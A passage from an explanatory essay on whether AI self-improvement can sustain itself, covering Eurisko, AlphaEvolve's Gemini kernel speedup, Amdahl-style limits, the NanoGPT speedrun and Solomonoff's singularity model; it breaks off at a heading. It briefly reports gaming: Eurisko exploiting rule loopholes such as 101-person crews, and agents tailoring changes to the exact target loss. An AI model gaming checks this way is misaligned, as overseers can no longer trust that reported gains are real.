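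The obvious remedy was to have the program study heuristics too, but this proved much harder than Lenat had expected. AM made new concepts by altering small pieces of Lisp code, and Lisp is close enough to mathematics that the altered code often described a useful mathematical idea. When Lenat tried altering heuristics in the same ways, the new rules were almost always useless or worse.

For Eurisko, he therefore designed a language that spread each heuristic across dozens of labelled "slots", such as the conditions for using it and the actions to take. A small change to one slot usually produced a rule that at least made sense. Eurisko stored heuristics in the same form as everything else it worked on, so a heuristic could examine or modify other heuristics, or even be applied to itself.

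Eurisko's best-known results came from Traveller, a science-fiction war game with an annual tournament in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet. The rules filled more than a hundred pages, and each ship had about 50 adjustable features. Eurisko started with a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. It altered the design, simulated battles between the versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. For example, it lowered its estimate of the value of energy guns because armour protected ships against them so cheaply. In *Eurisko, The Computer With A Mind Of Its Own*, published by the Alicia Patterson Foundation, the journalist George Johnson compared the process to natural selection.

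After 1,300 hours of computing, Eurisko had designed a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Experienced players jeered at the fleet, but it won the 1981 tournament, even though nobody connected with Eurisko had played the game before. The organizers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with fast ships that had no armour.

The second win is better evidence that Eurisko had improved its own methods. Many of its first designs were now illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics still worked. One was to choose a nearly extreme solution instead of the most extreme one, and Eurisko used it to quickly design a key ship in the new fleet. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons also applied the program to three-dimensional microelectronic devices, and it produced some novel designs and design rules.

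Eurisko had help from Lenat, who went through its work after every 12 hours or so of computing, deleting heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%, and thought that neither could have won without the other. He acknowledged that Eurisko had found loopholes in the game rather than principles of naval design. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99. The first hit left 100, which was enough for the ship to keep fighting as before.

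### Why Eurisko stalled

Despite these wins, Eurisko's improvements did not lead to an ever-growing number of further improvements. In one run it created a separate task list for Traveller, gradually ran out of things to try, and after some days merged the remaining tasks back into its general list for games.

In mathematics, Eurisko started with about 200 concepts. In about 500 hours it considered another thousand and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven of those were valuable new heuristics and seven were useful new kinds of slot. One of the heuristics was to look for a fast way to calculate an inverse function before using it even once. But Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, the two areas it was exploring.

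Changes to Eurisko's methods also took a lot of effort to test. Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because Eurisko might have to create and test a dozen concepts to find out whether the heuristic was any good. The most ambitious changes, those to the program's control code, never worked. Lenat had let Eurisko modify this code to improve it, but every attempt introduced bugs.

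Lenat's explanations mostly concern missing knowledge. He blamed the bugs on Eurisko's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. He thought the results in mathematics might reflect how thoroughly people had already explored the subject, since Eurisko did best in large search spaces that few people had explored. He later spent decades on Cyc, a project to encode everyday knowledge for computers to use, because he had concluded that programs like Eurisko had too little knowledge to keep learning.

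In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky attributed the failure to low returns, comparing Eurisko to someone whose bonds pay too little interest to buy many more. The comparison describes the stall more than it explains it, since the returns might have been low because Eurisko knew so little. The two accounts still imply different results from giving Eurisko more knowledge. It should have kept going if missing knowledge was the whole problem, but would have stalled again after another burst of discoveries if its way of searching for heuristics was too weak.

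Lenat's daily pruning makes it hard to choose between them. He was supplying knowledge and improving the search at the same time, so the results don't show how far Eurisko could have got without him or which kind of help it needed more.

Running GCC's bootstrap a fourth time would produce the same compiler again, because a compiler preserves the behavior of the program it compiles. Eurisko's design set no such limit on the heuristics it could find. The argument about capped speedups doesn't apply to Eurisko, because it could change its own methods, but it still stopped making progress. New learning methods can therefore keep a loop going only if each one makes it easy enough to find the next.

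## A faster kernel in Gemini's training

A compiler that compiles itself stops improving after one pass because its source code stays the same. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has Gemini, Google's family of AI models, propose edits to a program's source code, then tests the edited versions and builds on those that score best. Google used it to speed up a kernel that helps train Gemini, so Gemini helped speed up its own training. The kernel became 23 percent faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1 percent.

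### How AlphaEvolve found the speedup

Much of the work of training a large model is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Large matrices don't fit into a chip's small, fast memory, so the kernel divides each multiplication into blocks called tiles. If the tiles are too small, the chip spends too much time fetching numbers, and if they are too big, they don't fit in that memory. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices, the design of the chip, the memory that neighbouring operations need, and details of the compiler. Engineers could search for good tile sizes again whenever a shape changed, which interrupted research, or write a general rule by hand, which was slow and required deep knowledge of the hardware.

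Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve to find a better rule. They collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, gave AlphaEvolve half of them, and kept the other half to test the result. In each round, AlphaEvolve showed Gemini some earlier rules and their scores from a database, and Gemini proposed an edit. AlphaEvolve then timed the kernel with the edited rule on Google's own AI chips and stored the rule with its score. The faster Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many suggestions, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones. A bad rule could slow the kernel but couldn't change what it calculated, because the rule only decides how to divide the work.

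### Working back from 1 percent

Novikov and colleagues report "an average 23% kernel speedup" over the expert-written rule, and "a corresponding 1% reduction in Gemini's overall training time". A 23% speedup would normally mean that the kernel runs at 1.23 times its old speed, but it could also mean that the kernel takes 23% less time, which is a speedup of 1.30x. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, Alexander Novikov said that the team had optimized the kernel's "practical running time" by 23%, which fits the second meaning slightly better but doesn't confirm it.

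Either way, we can use the two percentages to estimate how much of the training time the kernel used to take. Suppose a training run lasted 100 days, so the new rule saves one day. If the kernel now runs at 1.23 times its old speed, it takes 18.7 percent less time, since 1 − 1/1.23 is 0.187. One day is 18.7 percent of 5.35 days, so the kernel used to take 5.35 days. If the kernel instead takes 23 percent less time, it used to take 4.35 days.

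| | 23 percent more speed | 23 percent less time |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel speedup | 1.23x | 1.30x |
| Kernel's time before, in a 100-day run | 5.35 days | 4.35 days |
| Kernel's time after | 4.35 days | 3.35 days |
| Training speedup if the kernel took no time | 1.057x | 1.045x |

The last row is Amdahl's limit. Even an infinitely fast kernel would speed up Gemini's training by less than 6 percent.

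Rounding makes more difference than which of the two meanings is correct. A reported 1 percent could be 0.5 to 1.5 percent, so under the first meaning the kernel could have taken between 2.7 and 8 percent of training time. At 8 percent, a faster kernel could speed up training by at most about 9 percent. The calculation also assumes that the average gain of 23 percent applies to the kernel's total running time, which would be wrong if the shapes that take the most time gained more or less than the others.

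Each further speedup of the same size would save less time. On the first reading, a second 1.23x speedup would save 0.81 days, a third 0.66 days and a fourth 0.54 days. An endless series of them would save 5.35 days in total, including the day saved by the first.

No kernel can reach even that limit, because a chip can do only so many calculations per second. *AutoKernel* (2026), a paper on a system that optimizes kernels automatically, lists how close some of the best kernels come to this peak. FlashAttention-2, a kernel for the attention step of a transformer, reached 50 to 73 percent of the peak on Nvidia's A100 chip, which left room for a speedup of 1.4x to 2x. Its successor reached 85 percent on the newer H100, leaving room for at most 1.18x. If Gemini's kernel had been at 50 percent of its peak before AlphaEvolve improved it, a faster kernel could have saved at most 2.7 days out of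 100. At 85 percent, it could have saved at most 0.8 days, which is less than AlphaEvolve saved, so the kernel was probably further from its peak than that. A new chip can do more calculations per second, but then much of the gain comes from the chip.

### Percentages of what?

AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel 32 percent faster and the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and outputs 15 percent faster, for one configuration of a model that runs on graphics chips to serve users. These speedups reduce the computing time needed to use that model but don't speed up Gemini's training, so they don't add to the 1 percent. Novikov and colleagues don't report how much faster the whole model became.

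AlphaEvolve's smallest percentage gain may have been its most valuable. Google's data centres sometimes strand computing resources, for example when a machine has run out of memory but still has idle processors. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the computing resources in all of Google's data centres. The data centres run far more than AI research, so the figure doesn't translate into a speedup for Gemini. The gain is also limited, because a scheduler cannot recover more than the machines would otherwise strand.

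A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported much bigger gains at other companies. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger sped up training and running its models of the forces between atoms by about 4x. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reported that a similar system at Meta sped up individual kernels by 1.2x to 17x.

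These gains probably depend heavily on how well people had already tuned the code. KernelEvolve's figures compare its kernels with PyTorch, a general-purpose library, whereas AlphaEvolve had to beat a rule that specialists had written for one important kernel. Tuned code leaves less room for improvement. *AVO* (2026) describes FlashAttention-4 as so highly optimized for Nvidia's Blackwell chips that improving it takes deep knowledge of the hardware, a broad search and repeated debugging. A 17x speedup is therefore poor evidence that the next round will bring another one. Google also sells AlphaEvolve to businesses and chose which customers' results to publish.

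### Growth spurts

To model a growth spurt, Cunningham and colleagues divide training into two necessary processes. Their computing costs add up, and efficiency is the inverse of cost, so

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI helps improve only A₂, the efficiency of the second process. Raising A₂ raises overall efficiency A, which makes AI more capable and so speeds up further improvements to A₂. But a 1 percent rise in A₂ raises A by only 1 percent times the second process's share of the computation, A₁/(A₁ + A₂), which shrinks as A₂ grows.

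In this table, A₁ stays at 2 and A₂ also starts at 2, so A starts at 1.

| A₂ | A | Second process's share of computation | Gain in A from the next doubling of A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% | 20% |
| 8 | 1.60 | 20% | 11% |
| 16 | 1.78 | 11% | 6% |
| 32 | 1.88 | 6% | 3% |

However large A₂ becomes, A never reaches 2.

The model also gives the point at which acceleration stops. The growth rate of A is the growth rate of A₂ multiplied by the second process's share, s. For A to accelerate, the growth rate of A₂ must rise faster than s falls. With this formula for A, the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive becomes

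p + qs − (1 − s) > 1

Here p is the percentage by which improvement of A₂ speeds up when A₂ rises by 1 percent and AI gets no better. It is low if each improvement makes the next harder to find. The variable q is the strength of AI's help, the percentage by which improvement of A₂ speeds up when A rises by 1 percent and AI becomes more capable as a result. The term 1 − s is the percentage by which the share falls when A₂ rises by 1 percent.

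Suppose that p is 1. This is a generous assumption, because A₂ would then keep growing at a steady percentage rate even without help from better AI. If q is 4, A accelerates until the second process's share falls to 20 percent. By then A₂ has quadrupled, but A has risen only from 1 to 1.6. A then continues towards 2 at a falling growth rate. Doubling q to 8 strengthens the feedback and delays the turning point until A is about 1.78, but it doesn't raise the limit.

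The Gemini kernel's initial share was only about 5.3 percent. With p at 1, improving this kernel alone would produce acceleration only if q were at least nearly 18, so a 1 percent rise in Gemini's training efficiency would have to make kernel improvement nearly 18 percent faster. Novikov and colleagues don't measure q, but they call AlphaEvolve's gains to its own infrastructure and models "moderate" and write that the feedback takes months to reach the next version.

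A spurt can also end because A₂ has a low ceiling. Even if a kernel running at half the hardware's peak speed accounted for half of all the computation, doubling its speed would move A only from the first row of the table to the second.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as when researchers make an existing model run faster. They expect less help with new architectures, which take a lot of computing to test. AlphaEvolve fits this pattern because it needs a program that can score each proposal automatically. Timing a kernel is quick, but finding out whether a new architecture learns better means training a model with it. AlphaEvolve can do this on a small scale. In one illustration, Novikov and colleagues have it edit the training code of an image classifier, and they consider it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on a single proposal.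 Training a model like Gemini takes far more, so AlphaEvolve could test a new learning method only on small models, and a method that works on those may not work on large ones.

### What happens when people enlarge the task

The calculation for Gemini assumes that Google keeps training the same model. Gustafson's objection to Amdahl's law applies here too, because Google could instead keep the running time the same and do more work.

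Gustafson gives a formula for this case, which he credits to his colleague E. Barsis. If a fraction s of the time on the new machine goes to work that did not speed up, and the rest runs N times as fast as before, then

scaled speedup = s + (1 − s)N

Suppose Gemini's kernel became 100 times as fast, which no real kernel could. The speedup for the same training task would be 1.06x. If Google instead kept the run at 100 days and used the kernel's 5.35 days to do 100 times as much multiplication, the scaled speedup would be 6.3x.

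*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) argues that the two laws are identical and that the dispute came from misunderstanding them. The example shows how both can be right. With the old kernel, the enlarged task would have taken about 629 days, with 85 percent of that time spent in the kernel. This share differs from the kernel's share of the original task because the task has changed. With 85 percent as the input, Amdahl's formula also gives 6.3x.

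The extra work also has to be worth doing. In the Sandia physics programs, the part that didn't speed up was mainly fixed overhead, such as loading the program, and it hardly grew when the simulation became more detailed. Most of the other 95 percent of Gemini's training is unlikely to be fixed overhead. A bigger model needs more attention calculations and more communication between chips as well as more matrix multiplication, so Google couldn't add work only to the part that got faster. It could use the saved day for more training of the usual kind, but that would add only about 1 percent.

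*Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a technical report from the same month as Gustafson's article, points out that the work in many scientific programs grows faster than the size of the problem. If the work grows with the cube of the size, 1,024 times as much work is enough for a problem only about 10 times as large.

Gustafson's argument is more persuasive when applied to engineers' time. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimize the kernel from several months of engineering work to days of automated experiments. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's original announcement, gives the earlier figure as weeks, but either would be a far larger speedup than 23 percent. Engineers can then tune kernels that weren't worth months of work, or move on to other problems. Suppose that 80 percent of training time goes to kernels that AlphaEvolve could make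 1.23 times as fast. Tuning all of them would make training 1.18 times as fast, compared with 1.01 times for the first kernel alone. Doubling the speed of all of them would make training 1.67 times as fast.

As in the four-part research cycle, improving one part increases the benefit of improving the others. At the start of the growth-spurt table, doubling A₁ would raise A by 33 percent. Once A₂ has reached 32, doubling A₁ would raise A by 89 percent, because the first process now uses almost all the computation. Researchers then have strong reason to switch to improving the first process, and a model that holds A₁ fixed leaves out this switch.

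Google has applied AlphaEvolve to a widening range of tasks. The company's 2026 update reports a 20 percent cut in the extra data that one of its databases writes to storage. In two days, AlphaEvolve also found better rules for what to keep in fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. *AI-PROPELLER* (Ananda, Gupta and Grossman, 2026) uses AlphaEvolve to extend Propeller, a tool like BOLT. Propeller had arranged instructions only within each function of a program, and the new version arranges them across functions, which allows far more arrangements. But Google's update reports no further cut in Gemini's training time, so it doesn't show that these gains are speeding up the loop that produces new models.

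Under Gustafson's reply, the loop can continue only if the new bottleneck is something that people or AI can keep improving. If A₁ is another kernel running at half its hardware peak, its speed can double once before progress stalls again. Cunningham and colleagues note that other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to improve by large factors. If A₁ depends on one of those algorithms, switching to A₁ could sustain the acceleration for much longer.

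The extra work must also make the next improvement easier to find. A finer physics simulation gave Sandia's scientists better results, but not a design for their next computer. A larger training run can produce a better Gemini, which can make AlphaEvolve better at searching. Novikov and colleagues have some evidence for this last step, since AlphaEvolve did worse at finding matrix-multiplication algorithms when they replaced its mix of models with a single small one. They also suggest training the next generation of models to reproduce what AlphaEvolve achieves through long searches. This would change what Gemini learns as well as how quickly it trains, and a kernel's hardware peak does not limit how much Gemini could gain from what it learns.

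## The public contest to train a GPT-2-level model faster

AlphaEvolve's kernel was one speedup in a training process that Google keeps mostly private. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, people have made more than 80 successive speedups to a single training task and published the code. They have cut the training time for a small language model from 45 minutes to under 80 seconds, and AI systems found some of the later speedups.

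The model must predict text about as well as the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues (2024) set out the rules in *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's code repository. Every run uses eight of Nvidia's H100 chips and the same stream of text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The run ends when the model's loss, a measure of its error on text outside the training data, falls to 3.28. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of about 1 in 27. Contestants can change almost anything else, but because results vary between runs, they must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target.

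The record times depend partly on the contest's rules. Compiling the program doesn't count towards a run's time, so after record 21 the organizers banned a setting that saved about 3 seconds of training but added about 25 minutes of compiling. In January 2025, when the official record was 2.99 minutes, they also excluded a 2.77-minute run from the records because it split the text into tokens differently.

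### From 45 minutes to 77 seconds

The table groups the records by their main changes. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model during training. The starting time comes from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2. The times up to record 21 come from Jordan and colleagues, and the time for record 77 comes from METR's (2026) history of the contest. Wang (2026) reported the final time, 77.34 seconds, in June.

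| Records | Main changes | Type | Minutes | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting program | | 45 | |
| 2 | Better learning rate, new way to encode word order | Optimizer and architecture | 31.4 | 1.43x |
| 3–4 | Muon, a new optimizer, and improvements to it | Optimizer | 22.3 | 1.41x |
| 5 | More modern layers | Architecture | 15.2 | 1.47x |
| 6–7 | Muon's work split between chips, newer software library | Kernels and systems | 12.0 | 1.27x |
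| 8–9 | Separate input and output layers, shortcuts between layers | Architecture | 8.2 | 1.46x |
| 10 | 16-bit numbers for intermediate results | Numerical | 7.8 | 1.05x |
| 11 | More shortcuts, doubled learning rate | Architecture and optimizer | 7.2 | 1.08x |
| 12 | FlexAttention, faster code for the attention step | Kernels and systems | 5.03 | 1.43x |
| 13–18 | Changes to attention, extra inputs to its layers | Mostly architecture | 3.4 | 1.48x |
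| 19 | 8-bit numbers in the output layer | Mostly numerical | 3.14 | 1.08x |
| 20–21 | Many small changes, smaller batches of text | Mixed | 2.93 | 1.07x |
| | New timing rules | | 3.00 | 0.98x |
| 22–77 | 56 more records | Mixed | 1.43 | 2.10x |
| Up to June 2026 | Later records | Mixed | 1.29 | 1.11x |

Apart from rounding, the speedups multiply to 34.9x, which is 45 minutes divided by 77.34 seconds. Each speedup is an old time divided by a new time, so the times in between cancel. The same change might have had a different effect at another point in the contest. For example, splitting Muon's work between chips gave a 1.16x speedup, but it would have had no effect before record 3 introduced Muon.

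Up to record 21, the rows for architecture multiply to about 3.2x, kernels and systems to 1.8x, the optimizer to 1.4x, numerical changes to 1.1x and the mixed rows to 1.7x. Much of the speedup therefore came from changing how the model learns. By early 2025, the record run needed 0.73 billion training tokens to reach the target instead of 10 billion, a 13.7x reduction. Training time had fallen by 15x, so processing each token had become only about 1.1x faster. The kernel and numerical changes gave a larger speedup than that, but some of the architecture changes probably made each token slower to process.

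*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion from rough estimates made with AI tools. Training time in the contest fell roughly in line with the number of calculations, and doing the calculations faster seems to have contributed relatively little.

The contest therefore combines constant-factor speedups with new learning methods. Even a new learning method can produce only a finite speedup on this task. An untrained model needs some calculations to reach the target, and eight chips can do only so many per second, so training time must have a minimum above zero. Nobody knows what that minimum is.

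### Are the gains getting smaller?

The first 20 improvements raised training speed by an average of 14.6 percent each, and the next 56 by only 1.3 percent. Contestants began by catching up with existing research. METR's history classifies a third of the later records as inventions of the contest, but only one of the first 20, the one that introduced Muon. Up to record 77, techniques imported from elsewhere sped up training by 6.7x, adapted techniques by 3.0x, and inventions by 1.6x.

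The later gains were small but numerous. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025, none of which saved more than about 4 seconds. It roughly estimates that changes to the learning method saved 19 seconds in total and engineering saved 9.

METR (2026) instead measured gains per hour of work. It interviewed two leading contestants, who estimated that six of their records had taken 142 hours for a combined speedup of 9.8 percent. It also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion, then raised those estimates because they were too low for the six records. The two methods give about 14 and 16 hours per 1 percent of speedup. At $150 an hour, METR rounds the cost of a 1 percent speedup to $2,500.

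Before record 19, each 1 percent had cost only about $200. Much of the difference comes from borrowed ideas, because the contestants did not pay for the original research. An invention took about eight times as much work per 1 percent as a borrowed idea. From record 19 to record 82, the cost per 1 percent stayed roughly level while training time fell by another 57 percent.

When each 1 percent improvement takes the same amount of work, a fixed amount of human effort produces a steady percentage growth rate. In the growth equation, E is then 1 before counting any help from better AI, and help that increased with A would push it above 1. This constant effort per 1 percent is the contest's most favourable evidence for a self-sustaining loop, but it is weak. METR calls its estimates highly uncertain and doubts that the effort would stay constant over a wider range. The estimates also leave out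 background work. One of the two contestants reported about 500 hours of thinking and discussion over a year, or nearly 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records. If such work has increased over time, the total effort per 1 percent has risen.

The contestants also got little help from their own speedups. Each had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." A faster run makes an idea quicker to test, but most of their time went into ideas that failed.

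Applying the infinite-product test to past records can't show whether the total speedup will be finite. Suppose that record number i brings a speedup of 1/i. For record 77 that is 1.3 percent, the same as the recent average, and the total speedup grows without limit. Suppose instead that each record after the 77th brings a gain 1 percent smaller than the one before. The total further speedup then never exceeds about 3.6x. After another 100 records, the two patterns would have produced further speedups of 2.28x and 2.25x, which would be hard to tell apart. After 1,000, they would have produced 13.8x and 3.6x. Only the minimum training time rules out the first pattern.

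### What AI agents have added

Four of the first 77 records credit an AI system as well as a person. Two of those systems each made the program about 1 percent faster, one by replacing slow loops with library calls and the other by merging two operations. Another, Station, found that one of the settings had no effect in the compiled program, a problem people had missed for months. METR's history rates none of the four as a deep idea, but the same is true of many recent human records. It also notes that nobody has published how much people guided these systems or how many of the systems' attempts failed.

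*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, which researchers at Meta published in 2025, tests AI agents under more controlled conditions. In each of its 19 tasks, an agent starts with the program from one record and must match the speed of the next, with or without a hint about the change. Even the best agents recovered less than half of the speedup, although people had already shown that all of it was possible.

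Newer agents have beaten the human records. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs, some lasting eight days, with 18 models on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The best agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the human record of 2,990. The agents were very good at tuning optimizers and combining known methods, but they struggled to think of new ideas. According to Prime Intellect, they needed new human records to keep improving.

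Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the system that produced the 77.34-second run in the main contest. The system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose what to try next. The previous record was 79.7 seconds, so the speedup was 1.03x.

### The apple-picking model

An agent can beat people at first and still fail to replace them. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks low apples cheaply but cannot reach the high ones, whereas a person picks more slowly but can reach them all. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then

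apples remaining = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on the person and the robot, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term is the share of all apples that are low and still on the tree, and the second is the share that are high and still on the tree. Spending on the robot reduces only the first term.

Suppose a tree has 1,000 apples and the robot can reach 50 of them. Suppose also that $1,000 of human work finds about 1 percent of the remaining apples, while $1,000 spent on the robot finds about 39 percent of those it can still reach.

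| Amount spent | Apples the robot finds alone | Apples the person finds alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| $2,000 | 32 | 20 |
| $5,000 | 46 | 49 |
| $10,000 | 50 | 95 |
| $100,000 | 50 | 632 |

The robot is ahead of the person until each has spent about $4,600. Spending a second $5,000 on the robot yields only four more apples. With a large budget, it is best to spend about $1,900 on the robot and the rest on the person.

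If the apples are improvements to AI, each harvest can produce a taller robot that reaches new apples. Cunningham and Shetty find that progress without people is self-sustaining only if

f(λ)β > 1

Now λ is the robot's current height, f(λ) is the number of apples per metre at that height, and β is how much the robot grows for each apple it picks. If there are ten apples per metre and each makes the robot 5 centimetres taller, a metre of growth leads to only another half-metre, and progress fades. At 15 centimetres per apple, a metre of growth leads to another metre and a half.

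The loop then depends on how many speedups are just beyond the agents' current abilities. Capped speedups become scarcer as agents use them up. The model leaves out the possibility that one discovery makes others possible, which could be the most valuable effect of a new learning method. It also assumes that agents only need to think, although in practice they need computing power to test their ideas.

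### How far $10,000 goes

METR's July study measured where this crossover falls in the speedrun. It defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents based on six models started from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of its experiments. METR then re-ran the agents' programs to check that the gains were real.

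The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were statistical noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made the program about 1 percent faster, for a horizon of $2,300. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5 percent faster, for a horizon of $3,300, which buys 22 hours of human work at $150 an hour. In April, Cunningham and Shetty had estimated in one passage that agents could contribute the equivalent of about a week of professional work, and in another that they could contribute about a month.

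The contest's maintainer thought only 50 to 60 percent of the speedup from these two models was good enough to accept. He liked GPT-5.5's redesign of the code that feeds text to the chips, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some changes were too closely tailored to the exact target loss of 3.28, such as freezing part of the model when its loss was within about 0.001 of that target.

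The results fit the apple-picking model only roughly. Each doubling of the budget added a similar amount to the newer agents' gains, so their progress slowed but did not stop. The dollar figures also depend heavily on the cost of human work. If each 1 percent improvement takes people $1,000 instead of $2,500, Claude Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120. If it takes them $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Record 78 also included earlier AI contributions, which may have left fewer easy gains, and METR's agents ran experiments inefficiently. METR did not test people and agents working together.

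Which record the agents start from also matters. METR initially started them from record 12 but did not use those results as evidence, because the models seemed to know about later records. Claude Opus 4.7 described some of its changes as known speedrun improvements.

### Why 52x faster code is not 52x faster research

Anthropic's tests of its own models have produced a much larger speedup. *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) describes a task in which a model speeds up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3x as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52x as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs 4 to 8 hours to reach 4x. Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* reported the 52x figure alongside Anthropic's call for safeguards against uncontrolled self-improvement.

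The 52x figure is how much faster the training code runs, not how much faster anyone does research. Dividing 52 by 4 also doesn't show how many times faster Claude is than a person at research. A 4x speedup is two doublings, and 52x is about 5.7. If a person could keep doubling the speed at the same pace, reaching 52x would take about 11 to 23 hours. It would probably take longer, because later doublings are usually harder.

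As with AlphaEvolve, the size of the speedup also depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The speedrun's contestants achieved a 15x speedup in their first eight months, then needed more than a year to double the speed again. At record 78, after people had already made most of the easy improvements, Claude Opus 4.8 found a 1.5 percent improvement. Prime Intellect notes that Anthropic's internal evaluation of automated AI research involves optimizing a model on CPUs, so success there may not carry over to the code that trains leading models on specialized chips.

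Even if a laboratory made its real training code 52x as fast, Amdahl's law would limit the benefit. In the imaginary laboratory with a 100-day research cycle, training takes 40 days. If training became 52x as fast, ignoring the 4x ceiling in that example, the cycle would shorten to 60.8 days, a total speedup of 1.64x.

The rise from 3x to 52x in eleven months is still good evidence that the models improved quickly at this kind of work. But the task is fixed, so a better model can only get closer to the maximum speedup possible on it.

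### The 700-fold fall

An obvious objection is that people have often been wrong about how far speedups can go. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the 2025 records had thought the contest was saturated after a speedup of about 15x. Contestants have since sped up training by another factor of 2.3.

The longer history strengthens this reply. Cunningham and colleagues cite a roughly 700-fold fall in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. About 23x of this came before the contest began, and the contest's first 77 records added another 31x. Anyone who had declared an end to progress after the first 23x would have missed that further 31x speedup.

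Other estimates vary with what they measure. METR's history cites Parker Whitfill's estimate of a 707x reduction in training time on the same hardware, and Hans Gundlach's estimate of a roughly 75x reduction in cost. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a 600x reduction in the cost of training GPT-2, from about $43,000 to $73, but that figure also reflects newer chips and uses a different test of the model's ability.

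Part of the fall has a known limit. Whitfill and Gundlach both find that the number of calculations needed fell by about 1.6x to 1.7x a year, or 27x to 41x over seven years. The remaining factor of 17 to 26 in Whitfill's total must have come from doing more calculations per second on the same chips, and those gains end at the chips' peak speed.

Nobody knows of a comparable limit on how far the number of calculations can be reduced, and the 700-fold fall is a good reason not to infer one from a year of slow progress. But the fall isn't evidence that reductions can continue forever. Another 700-fold fall from 77 seconds would mean training a model from scratch to GPT-2's level in about 0.11 seconds.

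New methods can be worth more outside the contest, where developers can use them to train better models. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two much larger models, adopted Muon. But the gains may shrink as models get larger. Jordan and colleagues used the contest's program from October 2024 to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times as many as the contest's model. It matched the GPT-2 model of that size at 2.5x lower cost than Karpathy's version, whereas the contest's small model was by then training 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as when the contest began. They expect some of the contest's other methods not to work at larger scales, especially those that impose extra structure on the model.

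## Computers that help design faster computers

Every run in the NanoGPT speedrun uses the same eight chips. Outside the contest, engineers keep using computers to design faster chips. If AI systems took over this work, each faster chip would also speed up the systems designing the next one. Computer scientists modelled this loop decades before any AI system could take part in it. In the simplest model, the loop reaches a singularity after four years.

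### Solomonoff's model

In the mid-1980s the cost of computing was halving about every four years. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists. If AI systems doubled that number, the cost would halve every two years.

His model has two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. If R is the yearly spending on machine researchers, then

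dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

In the first equation, the community grows faster as computing gets cheaper, because each dollar pays for more machines. The left-hand side of the second equation is the percentage growth rate of x. The constant 0.173 makes x double every four years while c stays at 1.

With any spending, c becomes infinite on a finite date. Solomonoff puts that date at 4.62 years when R is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. Cutting the spending to a hundredth delays the date only to 21.51 years.

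Solomonoff predicted at least a hundredfold growth in about 11 years, not an actual infinity. He pointed out that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. It had done so only because engineers kept introducing radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits.

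*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reduces Solomonoff's idea to a series. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The machine researchers then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The times add up to four years. Yudkowsky made the same argument on a mailing list in 1996, and Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness.

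### How much faster each generation must be

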